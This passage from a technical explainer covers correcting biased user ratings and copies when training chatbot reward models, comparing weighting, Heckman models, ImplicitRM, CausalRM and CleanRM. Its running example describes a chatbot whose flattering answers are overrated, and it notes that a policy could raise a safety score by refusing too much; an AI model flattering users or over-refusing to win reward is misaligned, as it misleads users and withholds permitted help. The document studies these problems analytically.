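The propensities don't have to be exact. In further simulations, the weighted estimates were never less accurate than the unweighted ones, even when the random sample was very small. However, the chance of a rating in those simulations depended only on the number of stars, as the method for Yahoo's data assumes.

The chatbot's users violate that assumption. Across both types, users rated 5.2% of good answers and 5% of bad ones, so a developer who applied these two propensities to every answer would barely change the ratings' relative weights. The estimated share of good answers would be correct overall, at 50%, but it would still be higher for flattering answers (56%) than for the other type (37%). To correct this, the developer would have to know that the type matters and estimate propensities separately for each type.

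### Small propensities and missing overlap

Weighting also requires overlap. Suppose a product hides the thumbs whenever the chatbot refuses a request. Refusals then have a propensity of zero, and no weight can make up for the missing ratings. The formula adds up only the ratings that exist, so its result doesn't show that refusals are missing.

Very small propensities cause a milder form of the same problem. Suppose users rate 7% of 5,000 flattering answers but only 0.1% of 5,000 correcting ones, regardless of whether they like the answers. The 350 ratings of flattering answers then each have a weight of about 14, and the five ratings of correcting answers each have a weight of 1,000. If one of those five users had clicked the other thumb, the overall estimate would move by ten percentage points. A common measure of the information in weighted data is the square of the summed weights divided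 by the sum of their squares. By this measure, the 355 ratings contain about as much information as 20 equally weighted ones.

Developers can limit the damage by capping the weights. With a cap of 100, the data would be about as informative as 249 equally weighted ratings, but the five ratings of correcting answers would represent 500 answers instead of 5,000. If we divide by the sum of the weights, the estimated share of good answers would typically be 42%, when the true share is 50%. Schnabel and colleagues derive an error bound with the same trade-off between bias and variance, which suggests that overestimating small propensities may sometimes be worthwhile.

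### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimation combines the weights with a model that predicts the label. Let μ(x) be the predicted chance that answer x is good, π(x) its estimated propensity, and S = 1 if it has a rating. The estimate is the average over all answers, rated or not, of

μ(x) + S × (L − μ(x))/π(x)

The first term is the prediction. The second uses the rated answers to correct it, weighting each prediction error by the inverse of the propensity. If labels are MAR given x, the result is right on average when either the predictions or the propensities are right. The MAR version of the running example shows how:

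| Predicted share good (flattering, correcting) | Assumed propensity (flattering, correcting) | Estimated overall share |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, 60% (correct) | 5.1%, 5.1% (wrong) | 50% |
| 46.3%, 46.3% (wrong) | 7%, 3.2% (correct) | 50% |
| 46.3%, 46.3% (wrong) | 5.1%, 5.1% (wrong) | 46.3% |

In the first row, the prediction errors average zero within each type, so wrong weights don't affect the result. In the second, the errors don't average zero, but weighting them correctly adds the missing 3.7 points.

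When the prediction and the estimated propensity are both slightly wrong, the bias for a given kind of answer is the prediction error multiplied by (1 − true propensity/estimated propensity). If the prediction is 10 points too high and the estimated propensity is 25% too high, the result is only 2 points too high.

Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025) study this estimator for users' ratings of language models in *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*. Ratings from the same user tend to resemble each other. If 35 users each gave the same verdict ten times, their 350 ratings would contain only 35 independent opinions, and the usual standard errors would be far too small. The researchers therefore recommend computing standard errors that treat each user as a cluster.

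Zeng and colleagues assume that the labels are MAR, and double robustness isn't guaranteed if they aren't. With the original MNAR ratings, the predictions would be 57% and 37.5% and the propensities 7% and 3.2%. Both would match the available data perfectly, and the estimator would return 47.3%, the same as weighting alone.

### Modelling the decision to rate

Economists often deal with MNAR data by modelling the decision to respond. The standard approach comes from James Heckman's work in the 1970s, which *Using Instruments for Selection to Adjust for Selection Bias in Mendelian Randomization* (2022) summarises. It uses two equations, one for the outcome and one for whether anybody observes it. Each contains a random error, and the two errors follow a joint normal distribution. If they are correlated, people who are unusually likely to respond also have unusually high or low outcomes. The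 average among those who respond is then

true average + c × λ

where c measures the strength of the selection and λ, the inverse Mills ratio, depends only on the response rate. It is 1.92 when 7% respond and 1.08 when 34% do, and it falls to zero as the rate approaches 100%. Analysts first model the response rate, then compute λ for each case and include it in the outcome regression as an extra variable.

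Suppose users score flattering answers out of ten. Of those who see only a button, 7% respond, and their average score is 6.92. Of those who see a pop-up, 34% respond, and their average is 6.08. The average is 0.84 lower in the second group, and λ is lower by the same amount (1.08 instead of 1.92), so c is 1. Subtracting cλ = 1.92 from 6.92 gives 5.0, the average the model predicts if everyone responded.

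This works because the pop-up changes how many people rate without changing how good the answers are. *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model* (2023) states the general requirement, called the exclusion restriction. The selection equation needs at least one feature that does not affect the outcome. (The two chatbot versions in the discussion of detection did the opposite. They changed the quality of the answers without changing how readily users with a given verdict clicked.)

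Without such a feature, the model can separate quality from selection only by the exact shape of the λ curve. *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) notes that Heckman's estimators can then perform poorly, and proposes a model that doesn't need the feature because it relaxes his assumptions of linear selection and joint normality. According to *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (2024), credible features of this kind are hard to find in existing data, but one study created its own by randomly varying how intensively researchers followed up participants in Moving to Opportunity, an American housing experiment. A chatbot developer could do the same by randomising the request for a rating.

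Even with a valid feature, the correction is only approximate. In the earlier pop-up example, 57% of ratings from the button and 47% from the pop-up were thumbs up. The same linear formula gives a true share of 34%, while the actual share is 40%. That is much closer than 57%, but thumbs up and down don't follow the normal distribution that the formula assumes, and two groups are too few to check the shape of the curve.

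*Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020) adapts Heckman's method to ranking systems that learn from clicks. The adapted method first estimates the chance that a user saw each document, then uses this estimate when predicting clicks.

### ImplicitRM

Copies and similar actions are harder to correct than thumbs, because they never record a negative verdict. Wang and colleagues presented a method for such data, ImplicitRM, at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. It assumes that a user copies an answer only if the user is satisfied and also disposed to act. This divides users into four groups:

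| Group | Satisfied? | Disposed to act? | Copies the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No |

ImplicitRM trains two small neural networks on top of a frozen language model. One estimates p, the chance that the user is satisfied with an answer, and the other estimates t, the chance that the user is disposed to act. An answer that somebody copied certainly belongs to the first group. For any other answer, the method uses the current estimates to compute the probability of each remaining group. The probability that the user was satisfied but passive, for example, is

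p × (1 − t)/(1 − p × t)

In the earlier example, an explanation satisfied 80% of its readers, and a tenth of those satisfied readers copied it. If the networks estimated both rates correctly, the probability that a reader who didn't copy the explanation was satisfied would be 78% (0.72/0.92). ImplicitRM uses such probabilities as partial labels to update both networks, then recalculates the probabilities and repeats. The satisfaction network becomes the reward model.

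Wang and colleagues tested the method on three preference datasets, after converting their labels to good or bad and simulating which good answers users would copy. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (treats uncopied answers as bad) | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
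| Inverse-propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Best other method on each dataset | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Inverse-propensity weighting barely helped on UltraFeedback and did worse than the naive method on HelpSteer. The researchers think such methods are weak because they were designed for explicit ratings and still treat uncopied answers as bad. The best of the other methods come from research on learning from positive and unlabelled examples or from noisy labels, and ImplicitRM beat them by a much smaller margin.

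The team then used reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train two policies, and had DeepSeek-V3.2 judge whether their answers to harmful requests were safe. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the share of safe answers rose from 83.8% with the naive method to 92.6% with ImplicitRM on HarmBench, from 90.1% to 97.1% on StrongReject, and from 76.5% to 88.3% on WildGuardMix. The best scores from the other methods were 90.6%, 94.4% and 84.1%. A smaller Qwen3 model also improved on all three benchmarks.

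The judge's instructions count any refusal as safe, so a policy could also score higher by refusing too much, and the paper reports no test on harmless requests. The simulated users also copy safe answers, but as we saw in WildChat and LMSYS, real users who make inappropriate requests often praise a model for complying.

### Is ImplicitRM unbiased?

Wang and colleagues prove that ImplicitRM's training objective is unbiased if its estimated group probabilities equal the true ones. But the true probabilities are unknown and cannot be estimated from copies alone, because the data show only how often users copy each kind of answer, which is the product p × t.

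In the earlier example, users copied the code snippet 30% of the time and the explanation 8% of the time. The snippet's 30% could mean that 60% were satisfied and half of those acted, or that 50% were satisfied and 60% of those acted. Both pairs fit perfectly, and ImplicitRM's updates would leave either unchanged, because any pair with the right product is a stopping point. If we start p and t at 50% for both answers and let them vary freely, they end at 55% each for the snippet and 28% each for the explanation. The snippet would therefore get the higher reward, although the explanation satisfies more readers (80% against 60%).

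The networks have to give similar outputs for similar answers, which rules out some of these solutions. But p and t play identical roles in the formula for a copy, and the two networks have the same architecture and inputs. Swapping them would leave the fit unchanged, so the likelihood can't determine which one measures satisfaction.

The method also assumes that, given the prompt and answer, satisfaction and the disposition to act are independent. The simulated feedback violates this assumption because satisfied users always acted and dissatisfied users acted half the time, before the researchers randomly masked or unmasked copies to reach their target overall rate. This particular violation doesn't show up in the data, because dissatisfied users don't copy anyway.

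A bigger problem is that the simulation, as described, gives every good answer the same chance of being copied, whether it is a code snippet or part of a casual chat. If so, the experiments omit the uneven propensities that the method is meant to correct, and they suit rival methods that assume a uniform chance. The researchers found that accuracy fell when they froze the action network, and took this as evidence that propensities vary. But freezing it at a wrong constant would lower accuracy even if the true propensity were uniform.

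ImplicitRM's results are good evidence that treating every uncopied answer as bad is a mistake, but much weaker evidence that the method can separate users' satisfaction from their copying habits in real logs.

### What could separate satisfaction from action

Several further assumptions would make the separation possible. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) assumes that the propensity depends on only a few recorded features, and that for every combination of those features some cases are certain to be positive. Suppose satisfied users are equally likely to copy any code snippet, and some snippets satisfy everyone. If users copy those snippets 50% of the time, t must be 50% for code. A snippet that they copy 30% of the time must then satisfy 60% of its readers.

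*Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues, 2022) instead assumes that both chances follow logistic curves with different parameters, and shows that the data then determine those parameters. This result depends on the assumed shape of the curves, as it does in a Heckman model without an excluded feature. Swapping the two curves leaves their product unchanged, so the analyst still needs some way to tell which curve describes which chance.

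A more convincing way to correct for selection is to show the same answer under different conditions. Search engines have a similar problem, because people click on a result only if they notice it and find it relevant. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) assumes that the chance of noticing a result depends only on its rank. *Identifiability Matters* (2023) proves when clicks are enough to recover relevance, up to a constant factor. The conditions under which results are shown, such as their rank, have to be linked, directly or through a chain, by items that appear under more than one of them.

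Suppose a large copy button prompts half of satisfied readers to copy, and a small one prompts a tenth. Users copy the snippet 30% of the time with the large button and 6% with the small one, so the small button produces a fifth as many copies. If they copy the explanation 8% of the time with the small button, we would expect 40% with the large one. The explanation therefore satisfies a third more readers than the snippet, which matches the true satisfaction rates of 80% and 60%. We could not make this comparison if the snippet had appeared only with the large button and the explanation only with the small one, because neither answer would show how the buttons differ. The calculation also assumes that satisfied readers' tendency to copy depends on the button and not on the kind of answer, which the earlier example contradicts.

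### CausalRM

*CausalRM*, by Wang, Pan and colleagues, addresses two problems with using clicks, copies and upvotes as feedback. The feedback contains mistakes, and users give it mainly when they feel strongly about an answer. To handle the mistakes, CausalRM uses a modified loss that is equivalent to the loss on error-free labels if the method's model of the errors is right. To correct for selection, it weights each training example according to its propensity, the probability that a user gives feedback on that response. The researchers report gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench.

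Those are large improvements in safety scores, but they don't show that the weights remove the bias. If the propensity depends only on the model's answer, feedback on the same answer gets the same weight whether it comes from a delighted user or a mildly disappointed one, even if the delighted user was twice as likely to give it. The weights would then correct for some answers attracting more feedback than others, but not for the effect of users' reactions on whether they give feedback.

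### Choosing labels with known probabilities

Developers can avoid estimating propensities by setting them. If software decides at random which answers to label and records the probability for each one, the correct weight for each label is the inverse of that probability. The probabilities may depend on anything recorded beforehand, as in active learning. For example, software could request labels for 20% of the answers that a reward model is unsure about and 2% of the rest, then give those labels weights of 5 and 50, respectively.

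Nwankwo, Goldkind and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Causal Annotations*, used such a design with a nonprofit that helps homeless people in New York. They wanted to know how outreach affects clients' progress towards housing. Experts could judge that progress from caseworkers' notes, but only at a cost. They point out that the assumption of ignorable missingness "is true by design" here, because they use only recorded information to choose which notes the experts read.

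A random first batch of labelled notes showed where outcomes were hardest to predict, and a second batch concentrated on cases where a label would reduce uncertainty most. Across simulated and real datasets, this method needed 43–91% fewer labels than random sampling for a confidence interval of the same width. Language models could read every note, but without further training, models with 12 billion and 235 billion parameters both underestimated clients' progress. Fine-tuning the smaller model on expert labels reduced this error.

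The guarantee holds only if the experts supply every label the software requests. Paid annotators reading documents can realistically do this. When users ignore requests, the labels again come from a self-selected group, as in an audit with many refusals.

The same principle applies to raters. Assigning prompts to them at random removes confounding, as we saw with red-team data, but developers may want medical experts to judge most medical answers. They can still correct for this if they also send some of those answers to laypeople and record the assignment probabilities. Suppose experts judge 90% of medical comparisons and prefer the more technical answer 80% of the time, while laypeople judge the other 10% and prefer it 30% of the time. The raw data then show 75% support for technical answers. If only 5% of the chatbot's medical users are experts, the correct figure for users is 0.05 ×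 80% + 0.95 × 30%, or 32.5%. Developers can recover this figure by weighting the recorded comparisons, but nearly all of the weight then goes to the laypeople's labels, which are only a tenth of the data.

### Combining a small audit with many ratings

A small audit can correct a large set of volunteered ratings if the selection process is simpler than the rewards. Suppose the ratings show 67% approval for flattering answers about poetry and 50% for those about medicine. An audit of flattering answers across topics finds that good ones are twice as likely to be rated as bad ones. If this ratio is the same for both topics, halving the odds of approval corrects the rates to 50% for poetry and 33% for medicine. The audit can be small because it only has to estimate this one ratio, while the volunteered ratings show how approval varies by topic.

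The size of the audit limits the correction's precision. With 200 audited answers of each type, the estimated gap in log-odds between correcting and flattering answers has a standard error of about 0.2. That is small enough to rank the types correctly, but at β = 0.1 an error of 0.2 would change the ideal policy's odds by a factor of about seven.

Doubly robust estimation is another way to combine the volunteered ratings with the audit. Developers can train a reward model on the volunteered ratings, use it to predict the verdict on every answer, and correct its average error with the audit. Because the audit's sampling probabilities are known, the result is unbiased even if the reward model is poor. A good reward model reduces the number of audited answers needed. If its predictions remove half of the variance in verdicts, 200 audited answers give as precise an estimate as 400 would without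 the predictions.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use a small set of clean labels to correct noisy ones. They let the chance of a wrong label vary from answer to answer, and note that noisy feedback alone generally can't reveal these chances. If μ is the chance that a good answer gets a bad label and ν the chance of the reverse, then

true share good = (recorded share good − ν)/(1 − μ − ν)

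Treating silence as disapproval is an example of this. A tenth of the readers who were satisfied with the explanation copied it, so μ is 90%. With ν at zero, a copy rate of 8% becomes 0.08/0.1, or 80%, after correction.

CleanRM trains a network to estimate μ and ν such that the corrected labels match the clean labels of similar answers, then uses these estimates to correct the reward model's loss. In simulations where 5% of the training labels were clean, this raised R² from −0.19 to 0.34 on HelpSteer, from 0.38 to 0.48 on UltraFeedback and from 0.65 to 0.80 on PKU-SafeRLHF. A reward model with the same correction but a single error rate for all answers reached only 0.10 on HelpSteer.

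The clean labels probably helped, but the experiments don't show how much. The best method without clean labels reached 0.29, 0.46 and 0.77. The main comparison also leaves out a reward model trained only on the clean labels. Pan and colleagues suggest getting clean labels through targeted expert audits, but if experts choose which answers to check, those labels may themselves be a biased sample.

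Here is how the main corrections compare:

| Method | Main assumption | Data needed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting by recorded features | Labels are MAR given those features | Features of rated and unrated answers | The verdict also affects rating, or a few weights dominate |
| Weighting by verdict | Rating habits are the same within each group | Ratings and a small random sample | Habits differ within a group |
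| Doubly robust estimation | MAR, with correct predictions or propensities | The same features and a predictive model | Labels are MNAR, or both models are wrong |
| Heckman model | Normal errors, and a feature that affects only rating | Ratings under different requests | The request changes verdicts, or the errors aren't normal |
| ImplicitRM | Satisfaction and action are independent given the answer, and something separates them | Copied and uncopied answers | It fits the copy rate but splits it wrongly |
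| CausalRM | Correct propensities and error model | Clicks, copies or upvotes | Propensities miss the user's reaction |
| CleanRM | Clean labels are representative | Noisy labels and a few clean ones | Experts chose which answers to check |
| Known annotation probabilities | Everyone asked supplies a label | A labelling budget and a record of the probabilities | People ignore requests |

### Propensities change with the model

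Users' rating habits depend on what they see, so propensities estimated for one version of a chatbot may be wrong for the next. Schnabel and colleagues note that the chance of a rating can depend on what the recommender displays, such as its own predicted rating. In search, a result that moves up the page gets more attention, which changes its propensity even though the result is the same.

Suppose an update makes the chatbot's flattery more charming but no more useful. Users still consider 40% of flattering answers good, but they now rate 15% of the good ones instead of 10%. Then 5,000 flattering answers get 300 thumbs up and 150 thumbs down. With the old propensities, these count as 3,000 good answers and 3,000 bad ones, so approval appears to rise to 50%.

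Developers could notice this error, because the weighted ratings add up to 6,000 answers when there were only 5,000. But the total can be right by accident. If users rated 13% of good answers and 4% of bad ones, the old weights would give 2,600 good and 2,400 bad answers. That adds up to 5,000, and the estimated share of good answers would be 52%.

Training makes errors in the correction more likely to matter, because a policy trained on corrected rewards will write more of whatever the correction overrates. It may also write kinds of answers that the old logs don't contain, and the old propensities give no information about those. Developers therefore need to label a new audit sample of the model's answers after each significant update, including the kinds that have become more common.
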